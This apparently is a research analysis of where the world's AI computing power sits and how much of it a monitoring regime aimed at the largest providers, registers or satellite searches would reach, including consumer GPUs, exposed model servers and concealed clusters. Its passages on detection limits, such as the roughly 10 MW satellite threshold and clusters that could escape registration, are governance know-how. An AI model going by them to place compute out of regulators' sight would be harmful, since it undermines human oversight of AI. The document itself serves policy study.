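Data on chip ownership mostly omit the companies that provide the buildings. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Of these four companies, Epoch AI's table of owners lists only Oracle.

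Abilene is typical of how Oracle operates. The company told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, and that leases cover the land, buildings and power. If Oracle owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, most of them were probably in other companies' buildings.

CoreWeave also appears to depend on outside hosts. Its managers said that it had installed over 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of "receiving access" to the data centers, which suggests that someone else was supplying the buildings. If CoreWeave leased space for its whole fleet, the two companies alone would have had up to 1.85 million H100e in leased buildings, or about 9% of the world total.

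The full share must be higher, because other hyperscalers lease data centers too. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle signed leases for more than 2 GW in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. But Oracle pays nothing until the landlord delivers a finished building with power, and 2 GW of IT power could run about 2.4 million H100e of GB200s, more than twice what Oracle seems to have owned at the end of 2025.

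Joint ventures and guarantees make it harder to say who is responsible for a site. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data center. Tunguz reports that Nvidia has $102 billion of commitments to lease cloud and data center capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. These commitments help neoclouds that have less cash than the hyperscalers, but a chip vendor can then be the formal tenant while another company's models run on the machines.

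A regime that relied on hosts would need its own list of buildings and landlords, because neither sales records nor satellite images would show a few racks that a neocloud had placed in an older colocation building.

### Enterprises' own servers

Some companies buy AI servers for their own use, for example to keep their data private. Nvidia's new customer breakdown gives only a loose upper limit on how many servers they buy, because it groups enterprises with neoclouds and industrial customers. Sales figures from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro would have a similar problem, since these firms sell to both cloud companies and enterprises.

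Shares of spending are also not shares of capacity. The 44% of Nvidia's data center revenue that came from outside the Hyperscale category overstates those customers' share of new computing power, for two reasons:

1. **Discounts.** If Hyperscale customers pay 5% to 10% less per chip, the other customers got only about 42% of Nvidia's chips.
2. **Other vendors.** Nvidia supplied only about 60% of all new computing power in 2025. If that was still true in October 2026, 42% of its chips would be about 25% of new capacity worldwide.

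Networking has the opposite effect. Nvidia counts cables and switches as data center revenue, and a company with a few servers needs fewer of them per chip than one with a giant cluster. An enterprise may therefore get more chips for each dollar it spends with Nvidia, though it is unclear how many more.

The table of owners gives a better upper limit for the end of 2025. Subtracting the listed owners' chips and smuggled chips leaves about 2.6 million H100e. If neoclouds own at least half of that, as Epoch AI thinks they may, enterprises, research institutions and everyone else own at most 1.3 million, or between 6% and 7% of the world total. Using the low estimate for smuggling would raise the limit to 1.5 million.

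Tesla is the only enterprise for which Epoch AI gives an individual figure. Tesla disclosed 120,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, but these are used for training, since its cars run their driving software on onboard chips. There are no comparable figures for how many chips banks, hospitals or manufacturers run in their own server rooms, or for how much of that hardware is used for inference.

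## Capacity in phones, personal computers and small private servers

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are all data center accelerators. Gaming graphics cards, phones and laptops can run AI models too, but nobody knows how much of their time goes to doing so. Their potential capacity depends on four factors:

capacity = devices in use × performance per device × share with enough memory × share of hours available

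The first two factors alone give a total comparable to that of the data centers. The third reduces this total by an amount that depends on the size of the model.

### How many graphics cards are in use

Jon Peddie Research tracks sales of add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into desktop PCs. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives sales of 12.5 million for that quarter and forecasts 193 million cards in use in 2030, with a decline of 2.5% a year. If the decline applies to cards in use, there were about 219 million in 2025. But Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) had forecast only 152 million for 2029, which by the same reasoning means about 157 million in 2024. Both forecasts are for a shrinking market, so the increase from 157 million to 219 million must be mostly a revision of the estimate.

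A round figure of 200 million cards is reasonable, but it could be low because it equals only four years of sales at the current rate, and many cards last longer. The RTX 3060 is two generations old, but 3.57% of surveyed users of the game store Steam still had one in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, just behind the 3.68% who had the leading card, the RTX 5070. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* forecasts that the installed base of all PC graphics processors, including those built into the main processor, will be almost 3 billion in 2029, equal to nearly ten years of sales. Ten years of add-in board sales would be about 500 million cards. Neither the 200 million nor the 500 million includes the graphics chips in gaming laptops.

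Shipments of desktop processors fell 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which Peddie blames on the memory shortage, war and tariffs. Graphics card sales rose 6.6% over the same period, perhaps because buyers expected prices to rise further. Peddie had earlier predicted that sales of both PCs and cards would drop by almost 10% in 2026, I-Connect007 reports. A 10% drop in a year's card sales would leave only about 2.5% fewer cards in use than otherwise. The larger effect of a long shortage would be to keep cards with large memories rare.

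### The total on paper

The calculation that follows is an illustration based on manufacturers' specifications and round numbers, not a published estimate. It uses the RTX 3060 as the average card. At about 102 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an RTX 3060 is 0.052 H100e:

200 million × 0.052 ≈ 10 million H100e

If every card were an RTX 5070, which performs about 247 trillion operations per second, the total would be 25 million H100e. So gaming cards had between 0.5 and 1.25 times the computing power of all the data center chips sold by the end of 2025.

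Apple rates the AI processor in the iPhone 16 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, or 0.018 H100e. A hypothetical half a billion phones of that class would add 9 million H100e. Microsoft requires laptops with its Copilot+ label to perform at least 40 trillion AI operations per second, so every 100 million of them would add at least 2 million H100e. Apple doesn't report how many Macs it sells.

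But data center capacity is growing much faster. If all 50 million graphics cards sold in a year were RTX 5070s, they would add about 6 million H100e, and some would only replace older cards. Data center chips are projected to add about 33 million H100e in 2026.

### How much memory the cards have

A device can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, Qwen3-8B takes up about 4 GB, Qwen3-32B about 16.5 GB and Kimi K2.6 500 GB when each weight is stored in 4 bits. Qwen3-8B fits on a graphics card with 8 GB, which leaves some room for the user's text and the display. Qwen3-32B needs a 24 GB card.

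The best public data on graphics memory come from Steam's monthly survey, but its results have been erratic.

| Graphics memory | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The July figures come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* and the November ones from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Most of the change happened in November, when the 16 GB share fell by more than nine percentage points. Millions of people did not swap their cards in a month, and TechPowerUp notes that the survey's list of card models showed no similar change. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. The July figures may be wrong instead. HotHardware attributed the high 16 GB share to a quirk in the survey, since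 older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam, and TechRadar reports that the share was only 6.8% in August 2025.

About three quarters of systems had at least 8 GB in both months, but the share with 24 GB more than halved, so the estimate for Qwen3-32B has to be a range. The survey covers only Steam users who opt in, and it includes laptops, so applying its percentages to 200 million desktop cards gives only a rough estimate.

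The table below shows the effect of each memory requirement and compares memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model can generate text. The RTX 3060 has a bandwidth of 360 GB per second. The table uses the RTX 3090 to represent 24 GB cards. It has a bandwidth of 936 GB per second and can perform 284 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| | Cards | Computing power | Memory bandwidth |
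|---|---|---|---|
| All graphics cards | 200 million | 10 million H100e | 72 million TB/s |
| Able to hold Qwen3-8B | 150 million | 8 million H100e | 54 million TB/s |
| Able to hold Qwen3-32B | 5 to 11 million | 0.7 to 1.6 million H100e | 4 to 10 million TB/s |
| Able to hold Kimi K2.6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Data center chips sold by the end of 2025 | | 20 million H100e | Over 41 million TB/s |

The data center total includes the memory bandwidth of 48,000 Blackwell racks at 576 TB/s each, using Epoch AI's figures, and 4 million Hoppers at the H100's 3.35 TB/s each. Including chips from Google, Amazon and other vendors would raise the total.

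Gaming cards compare better with data center chips on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. An RTX 3060 has about 5% of an H100's arithmetic throughput but 11% of its bandwidth. Together, the gaming cards have more bandwidth than the Nvidia data center chips in the table, even if only cards that can hold Qwen3-8B are counted. Requiring enough memory for Qwen3-32B then cuts the cards' combined bandwidth by about 86% to 94%. None of the cards can hold Kimi K2.6, whose weights alone would require sixteen RTX 5090s with 32 GB each.

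Computers that share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics chip can hold larger models. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, note that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which no gaming card could hold, fits on an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. The M4 Max reads 546 GB per second, so a million such Macs would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 0.5 million TB/s. These Macs would not change the comparison unless tens of millions of people owned one.

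Finally, if owners made their cards available for eight hours a night, the 54 million TB/s for Qwen3-8B would average 18 million over the day. The range for Qwen3-32B would fall to between 1.4 and 3.4 million.

### One device, one user

Most home cards would do far less work than even these reduced figures suggest, because each has only one user. To write a token with Qwen3-8B, a card has to read about 4.1 GB of weights, so an RTX 3060 can write at most:

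360 GB/s ÷ 4.1 GB ≈ 88 tokens per second

If 150 million cards did this nonstop, they would produce 13 billion tokens per second. That is about two-thirds of the 20 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Blackwell racks on short requests, although the racks would be running a model with about 120 times as many weights.

But if each owner asked for ten answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, the card would finish them in less than two minutes and do no AI work for the rest of the day. All 150 million owners together would use an average of about 17 million tokens per second. At Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second per rack, 43 GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6, with about 3,100 GPUs in total, could meet that average demand, though busy hours would require more. Data centers can serve this many people with so few GPUs because they batch many people's requests.

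Batching also saves energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that serving 64 requests at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as serving one. Even with a single request, Nvidia's B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as energy-efficient as the M4 Max. So a company with access to data center chips has little reason to use consumer devices, unless it wants privacy or to avoid monitoring.

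### What local models can do

The same study provides the most detailed evidence on how useful such devices are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected over a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems, and ran them on more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. A language model judged whether these models' answers to the ChatGPT prompts were at least as good as those from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model. The researchers compared answers to the other queries with reference solutions.

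| Model | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 71% |
| Best of all local models for each query | 88.7% |

The 88.7% in the last row is the study's headline result, but it overstates what a user would get. It counts a query as answered if any of the models succeeded, and a real system can't know in advance which model will succeed. Having over 20 attempts also raises the chance of a lucky correct answer. One of the tests, MMLU-Pro, offers ten choices per question, so 20 models guessing independently at random would include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect, which is why their local models beat the best of three frontier models on some tests.

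The 71% is a fairer measure of the best local model, up from 23% in 2023 and 49% in 2024. But gpt-oss-120B needs about 60 GB of memory, so hardly any of the 200 million cards can run it. For someone whose card has 8 GB, the relevant figure is Qwen3-8B's 57.5%.

The best single local model succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the general reasoning problems. The main results cover single questions, whereas agents often send requests that are too long to fit in a home graphics card's memory. Qwen3-8B stores about 74,000 values for each token, so at one byte per value, the 88,000 input tokens of a median AgentX request would need 6.5 GB on top of 4.1 GB for the weights, which is more than an 8 GB card can hold.

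Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. The real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. It is also longer for most PC owners, since few have a card with as much memory as an RTX 5090.

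Newer evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but the largest open models don't fit on one card. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in about 18 months, or by late 2027. That is a longer lag than Epoch AI's range, though Osman called the forecast conservative. Independent speed tests of consumer hardware are scarce. As of July 2026, Artificial Analysis had announced benchmarks for workstations and portable devices but had not published them.

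If the lag stays near a year, more devices will be able to reach a given level of ability even if nobody buys new hardware. A limit on inference at the largest providers would therefore restrict access to the newest abilities for longer than to older ones. The exception is work that needs very large numbers of tokens, which home devices can't produce unless they are pooled.

### Scans for self-hosted model servers

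Some people run models on their own hardware and connect them to the internet, where outsiders can count them. Researchers at SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, an internet-scanning company, searched for computers running Ollama, a popular program for serving open models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. China had a little over 30% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

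Far fewer were online at any one time. The scan detected 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. About 5,000 had both high availability (online 87% of the time on average) and more advanced features.

The models on these hosts were consistent with the memory figures. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the model formats used 4-bit weights. Computers on home and telecom networks held more models on average but were less often running one when scanned. Small cloud providers' machines were more consistently active.

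By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, hyperscalers hosted 32% of the exposed servers, and the data center totals already include any accelerators in those machines. Telecom or residential networks hosted another 32%. Some hosts may have no GPU, because Ollama can also run on an ordinary processor.

The scan doesn't measure computing power, but the possible total is small. If each of the 175,108 hosts had one RTX 3060, together they would have about 9,000 H100e, and the core of 23,000 hosts would have about 1,200 H100e. Even if every host had an H100, their total would be less than 1% of the data center total.

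But the scan probably misses most private servers. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan found only servers whose owners had changed that setting. It would also miss phones, servers behind a firewall, and computers that use other software. If 10% of self-hosted servers were exposed, there would be about 1.75 million in total, or 17.5 million if 1% were exposed. Assuming one RTX 3060 per server, that would be about 90,000 or 900,000 H100e, respectively. Nobody has measured the share that is exposed, so the scan can't give an upper limit on capacity.

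Tracing the owners would also be hard. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but often nobody can do the same to a home computer.

### Networks that rent out consumer GPUs

Companies such as Vast.ai and Salad run marketplaces where people can rent out their graphics cards. Other people can then use cards that would otherwise sit idle, so each device is no longer limited to one user. For a model that fits on one card, a customer could rent thousands of cards and send each a separate stream of requests.

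Large models are much harder to run this way, because cards in different homes have to exchange data over the internet. Suppose sixteen RTX 5090s each hold a sixteenth of Kimi K2.6, and passing data from one home to the next takes 30 milliseconds. Every token has to go through all sixteen cards, which takes about half a second, so each user gets roughly two tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes in its model of data center capacity that users expect at least 35. The network could process many requests at once, so it might still suit work that isn't urgent, such as generating training data overnight. But the sixteen cards would have almost no memory left for the requests themselves, so in practice the network would need more cards.

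The number of cards registered with a rental network is a poor measure of its capacity. Owners can disconnect whenever they want to play a game, offer the same card on several networks, or misreport what they have. Some of the hardware may also be in small data centers and already counted in sales data. A better measure would be the GPU-hours customers paid for, broken down by card type. The companies that run the networks would have those records, so a regime could learn more by asking a few of them than by trying to find each card's owner.

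## How much capacity monitoring the largest providers would cover

A regime that dealt only with the largest providers would not reach home graphics cards, private servers or small clouds. Its coverage is the share of capacity that it would reach:

coverage = capacity held by the monitored parties or sites ÷ total capacity

The count of a company's chips and the total it is divided by have to describe the same date and the same stage of deployment. Dividing a company's running chips by all the chips vendors have sold makes coverage look too low, because the total includes chips still waiting to be installed. The choice of whom or what to monitor affects the coverage estimate more.

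### Owners, sites and users

| Monitored parties or sites | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, as owners | 71% | 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 |
| The same five, CoreWeave and xAI | 78% | same |
| Those seven and Chinese companies' official holdings | 83% | same |
| Five frontier developers, as users | 38% | 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 |
| 99 large sites | 46% | all capacity running in December 2026 |
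| The five largest of those sites | 13% | same |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives almost the same figure for owners. It reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to named companies and that another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, though these counts are actually in H100e. The figure comes from the same data, so it is not a second estimate.

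Coverage by site is lower because each hyperscaler spreads its chips over many buildings. Measured coverage also depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched for sites. Epoch AI's coverage rose from 27% in July 2026 to 46% in December, mostly because it added sites to its database. Koopmanschap and Barten use the November 2025 figure of 15%. The five largest sites have 28% of the IT power in the database. If they have the same share of its computing power, inspectors who visited only those five would see about 13% of the world's running capacity.

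The share of capacity covered by monitoring the largest users depends on which total it is measured against. The five largest US developers' 6.1 million H100e is 31% of the 20 million sold, which includes chips not yet running. It is 38% of the running total if chips took one quarter to deploy. If they took two quarters, it would be 51% of the 12 million running, or 46% if the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory also fell by 25%, as the total does.

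Cloud companies serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own platforms, and counting the chips they use for this could add as much as five percentage points, according to Epoch AI. Monitoring five users would still cover much less than monitoring five owners.

### The remainder in absolute terms

The 17% of capacity outside the seven companies and China's official holdings is about 3.3 million H100e, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It is divided among neoclouds, enterprises, research institutions and buyers of smuggled chips.

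If coverage stays constant, the uncovered capacity grows as fast as the total. If about 53 million H100e have been sold by the end of December 2026, as projected, the uncovered 17% would be 9 million. To keep it at 3.3 million, coverage would have to rise to 94%.

Coverage has been rising, though more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, so the share may have stopped rising since.

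AI 2027's April 2025 forecast offers a partial check on Epoch AI's figures. It put 27% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024 in two categories, the rest of the United States (which includes Oracle and CoreWeave) and the rest of the world. Adding Oracle and CoreWeave to Epoch AI's remainder gives about 26% for the end of 2025. The dates are a year apart, and the forecast used some older Epoch AI estimates, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

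In the same forecast, ownership becomes more concentrated, and the two categories' share falls to 14% by the end of 2027. But the world total also reaches 100 million H100e, so 14% would be 14 million, about as much as the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Unmonitored capacity can therefore grow even as coverage rises, if the total grows quickly enough.

Coverage by user could rise faster. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this projection naive, and such growth would require the two companies to keep raising money at an extraordinary rate.

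### Coverage of inference

The 83% is a share of all computing power, including chips that train models. If monitored and unmonitored owners use different shares of their chips for inference, a regime concerned with inference has a different coverage. Let c be the coverage of all capacity, a the share that monitored owners' chips spend on inference, and b the same share for everyone else:

coverage of inference = (c × a) ÷ (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

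Suppose the monitored owners' chips spend 50% of their capacity on inference and the rest spend 80%:

(0.83 × 0.5) ÷ (0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.8) = 0.415 ÷ 0.551 ≈ 75%

Only the ratio of b to a affects the result. Coverage would be 71% if unmonitored owners used twice as large a share for inference as monitored ones, and 91% if they used half as large a share.

A ratio above one is more likely, since most enterprises and most customers of small clouds run models that someone else trained. But neoclouds also rent chips for training, and nobody has published the split between training and inference for the remainder.

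The same adjustment lowers coverage when capacity is counted by user. If the five developers use 45% of their capacity for inference and everyone else uses 60%, monitoring those five would cover 32% of the world's inference, compared with 38% of its running capacity.

### Adding consumer devices to the total

The total so far includes only data center chips. Adding devices in homes and offices lowers coverage by an amount that depends on which devices count as usable. The 5 million in the table is an assumption, equal to half the theoretical computing power of all desktop graphics cards. The other rows use the estimates for graphics cards that can hold particular open models.

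| Devices added to the total | H100e added | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83% |
| Cards able to hold Qwen3-32B | 0.7 to 1.6 million | 77% to 81% |
| An assumed 5 million usable | 5 million | 67% |
| Cards able to hold Qwen3-8B | 8 million | 60% |
| All graphics cards | 10 million | 56% |

Coverage depends on which models the regime is concerned with. No gaming card can hold Kimi K2.6, so for models of that size coverage stays at 83% unless people pool their cards. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, it is about 60%. The lower figures overstate the gap in coverage because they measure what the hardware could do, and a card with one user is idle most of the day.

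Coverage also depends on data center chips missing from Epoch AI's sales count, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. At 10%, they would add about 2.2 million H100e. Coverage would fall to 75% if monitored owners had none of these chips and rise to 85% if they had all of them. Meta and Microsoft own some of them, so the true figure is between the two.

### Errors that move together

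Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty intervals for different owners are correlated. The estimate for each hyperscaler is a share of Nvidia's total sales plus any chips from other vendors, so an error in Nvidia's total raises or lowers all five estimates. The share of capacity that monitoring these five would cover is therefore more reliable than the estimates of their holdings.

Suppose, in round numbers, that Nvidia supplied 12.5 million of the 20 million H100e, that the hyperscalers own 60% of Nvidia's part, and that Nvidia in fact sold 10% more than the model says. The total rises by 1.25 million. The hyperscalers get 0.75 million of that. The other 0.5 million goes to the remainder, because the estimates for CoreWeave and xAI come from power and site data, and the one for China comes from separate revenue figures. Coverage hardly changes:

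(16.7 + 0.75) ÷ (20 + 1.25) ≈ 82%

But the remainder grows 15%, from 3.3 to 3.8 million H100e. Analysts calculate it by subtraction, so every error in the other rows affects it.

The coverage percentage is more sensitive to an error in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales. If they own 55% of the Nvidia capacity instead of 60%, about 0.6 million H100e move from monitored owners to the remainder. Coverage falls to 80%, and the remainder grows by 19%.

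Past corrections have been about this large. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share at about two thirds before the correction for Oracle's chips. An uncertainty of about five percentage points is therefore reasonable for the share of data center chips, before any adjustment for inference or consumer devices.

The share of computing power outside the monitored companies also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and official Chinese buyers hold roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips. These other owners hold only 17% of the world total across all chips, because Google and Amazon own all of their TPUs and Trainiums. The 17% therefore understates the share of Nvidia hardware on which someone could run a model outside the monitored companies.

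### Owners that cannot see what their customers run

A company may not know which model is running on a chip it owns, and this limits what a monitoring regime could learn from owners. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough division of the 15.6 million H100e that the seven US companies hold.

1. **Google.** About 1.6 million H100e, the 65% of its cloud capacity that doesn't serve DeepMind, runs outside customers' work. That leaves 3.4 million for Google's own.
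2. **Meta and xAI.** Neither had a large cloud business at the end of 2025, so their 2.3 million and 0.55 million H100e ran almost entirely their own work.
3. **Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.** They own about 7.75 million H100e and rent much of it out.

Owners therefore use at least 6.2 million H100e, or 31% of the world total, for their own work. Customers could be using as much as 9.4 million, or 47%. That is an upper limit, because Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, and Microsoft knows which models it is running when it serves OpenAI's models to its cloud customers.

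OpenAI and Anthropic know what they run on the chips they rent. Their fleets came to about 2.9 million H100e, nearly all of it owned by the seven companies. Adding this to the capacity the owners use for their own work gives 9.1 million H100e, or about 46% of the world's AI computing power. The seven owners and two of their largest customers could together report which models were running on that share, even though the seven own 78% of the total. Including Microsoft's and Amazon's own work would probably raise the 46% somewhat.

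Some proposals would have cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes this for customers whose computing use passes a threshold. According to the paper, few developers are likely to reach that level, since the largest AI systems need far more computing and money than the rest. The paper also describes two problems: providers can't easily tell in advance who will cross the threshold, because use accumulates over time, and the privacy and confidentiality terms of cloud contracts keep them from seeing exactly what a customer is doing.

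Such a scheme would reveal who was renting the chips and how many hours they used, but not whether they were training a model or serving one. The paper mentions a "proof of inference" that customers could use to confirm what they had used the computing for, but notes that nobody had yet explored the idea. It treats oversight of computing used for deployment as a possible future policy.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates checks on where chips are, on who acquires or has access to them, and on what they are used for. Each type of check has its own coverage, and the ownership figures describe only part of the second. Legal authority to check also doesn't guarantee that anyone does it. According to IAPS, the US agency that enforces export controls was struggling in July 2026 to carry out its existing checks, largely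 because of a small budget and outdated technology.

### What published proposals would register

Most published proposals for international agreements set a minimum size instead of naming companies. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Four specify thresholds, mostly for training, and four focus on verification methods and leave the numbers unspecified.

The lowest threshold for hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require registration of every set of chips above 16 H100e. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available.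 They would update it at least every 90 days. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same threshold.

Two other proposals in the comparison, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, set limits in operations per second. Dividing these limits by the H100's 8-bit rate converts them to H100e, the unit used for MIRI's. If the limits refer to 16-bit operations instead, the H100e figures would be twice as high.

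| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 50 H100e) | 10¹⁹ (about 5,000 H100e) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations per second (about 500 H100e) | 10²⁰ (about 50,000 H100e) |

All the figures in the table are far smaller than the fleets of the largest providers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.48 million H100e, is about 30 times the highest figure. In principle, the three proposals would cover nearly all data center capacity, including most of the 3.3 million H100e that a regime limited to the largest providers would miss.

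Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100e with training in mind. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which monitoring of training runs starts under their agreement, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which the agreement prohibits them. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also expect smaller clusters to be increasingly hard to find.

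The threshold leaves out nearly all consumer hardware. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Measured by 8-bit speed, the gap is often wider, since 16 H100e equal about 130 RTX 5070s or 300 RTX 3060s. If all desktop graphics cards add 10 million H100e to the total, a perfect register of the 20 million H100e in data centers would cover only 67% of it.

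Research on verification has often focused on larger-scale uses of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. It divides the task into checking the uses that a state declares and making sure that it has no undeclared ones. The second part includes looking for hidden data centers and for large, scattered collections of chips. A high coverage figure can't rule out undeclared uses, because it is based only on known capacity.

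Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) draw a similar division by type of hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). They think states could verify AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but expect AI on mobile devices to be much harder to verify.

Rules written for training can also exempt hardware that matters for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses excluding small clusters from further monitoring because they can't support large training runs, though it warns that developers may learn to train across many small clusters at once. It also expresses hope for future chips that run models well but train them very inefficiently. Such chips would be among the most important to count under an agreement on inference, even though an agreement on training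 could safely ignore them.

### How much of the remainder a search would find

Registering everything above a threshold requires finding the owners who don't come forward. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. They argue that this would secure most chips quickly, because "the vast majority of AI chips are housed in relatively few facilities".

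They estimated how quickly the chips would be registered by fitting a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are very large and most are small, to a dataset of AI supercomputers. Such a dataset contains little information about small clusters, so the fit is less reliable for them. Epoch AI's 99 large sites hold about half of running capacity, so its data are consistent with the claim only if "relatively few" means several hundred. That may still be manageable. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

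The remainder would be harder to search. If all 3.3 million H100e were in facilities of 10,000 H100e each, there would be 330 facilities. There would be 3,300 facilities at 1,000 H100e each, and 33,000 at 100 H100e each.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that the physical signs of a data center fade over just this range:

- **10,000 H100e** draws about 10 MW and needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks out of place on a small building.
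- **1,000 H100e** can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.
- **100 H100e** fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with cooling units like those on many ordinary commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for the limit is a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both counts include data centers that do no AI work.

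The 10 MW limit on what satellites can reliably detect is becoming less useful for inference each year. If all 10 MW is IT power, a site at this limit could run about 4,400 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips, or 11,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates each of these chips, when installed in a large rack, at about 25 H100s for agentic work, so the site could do as much of that work as 110,000 H100s.

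Sales records can reveal owners whose buildings look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI did not assign to a named company, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They use this million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone extends to 1.6 million. One operator is also very unlikely to hold all the missing chips. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The upper end is only 3% of the remainder.

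### What the remainder could do

Monitoring providers is practical because a few of them own most of the capacity. Seven companies own 78% of the world's AI computing power, and all seven have their headquarters in the United States, so one government has legal authority over their records. Finding the same amount of capacity building by building would take far more work. Monitoring these companies would probably cover an even larger share of the computing power that runs the most capable closed models, because the models' developers run them mainly on chips rented from these companies and don't give the weights to anyone else.

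Open-weight models weaken this argument because anyone with enough chip memory can run them. They have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months, and the largest of them fit easily on the chips outside the monitored providers.

Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwells sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 on short requests. If owners outside the large companies had a quarter of the Blackwells, as they do of Nvidia's computing power overall, their chips could generate roughly 5 billion tokens per second. With 80% of those chips running and half of the running chips serving users, they would generate roughly 2 billion for users. By comparison, Google may have been generating only about 130 million tokens per second across all its products in the spring of 2026.

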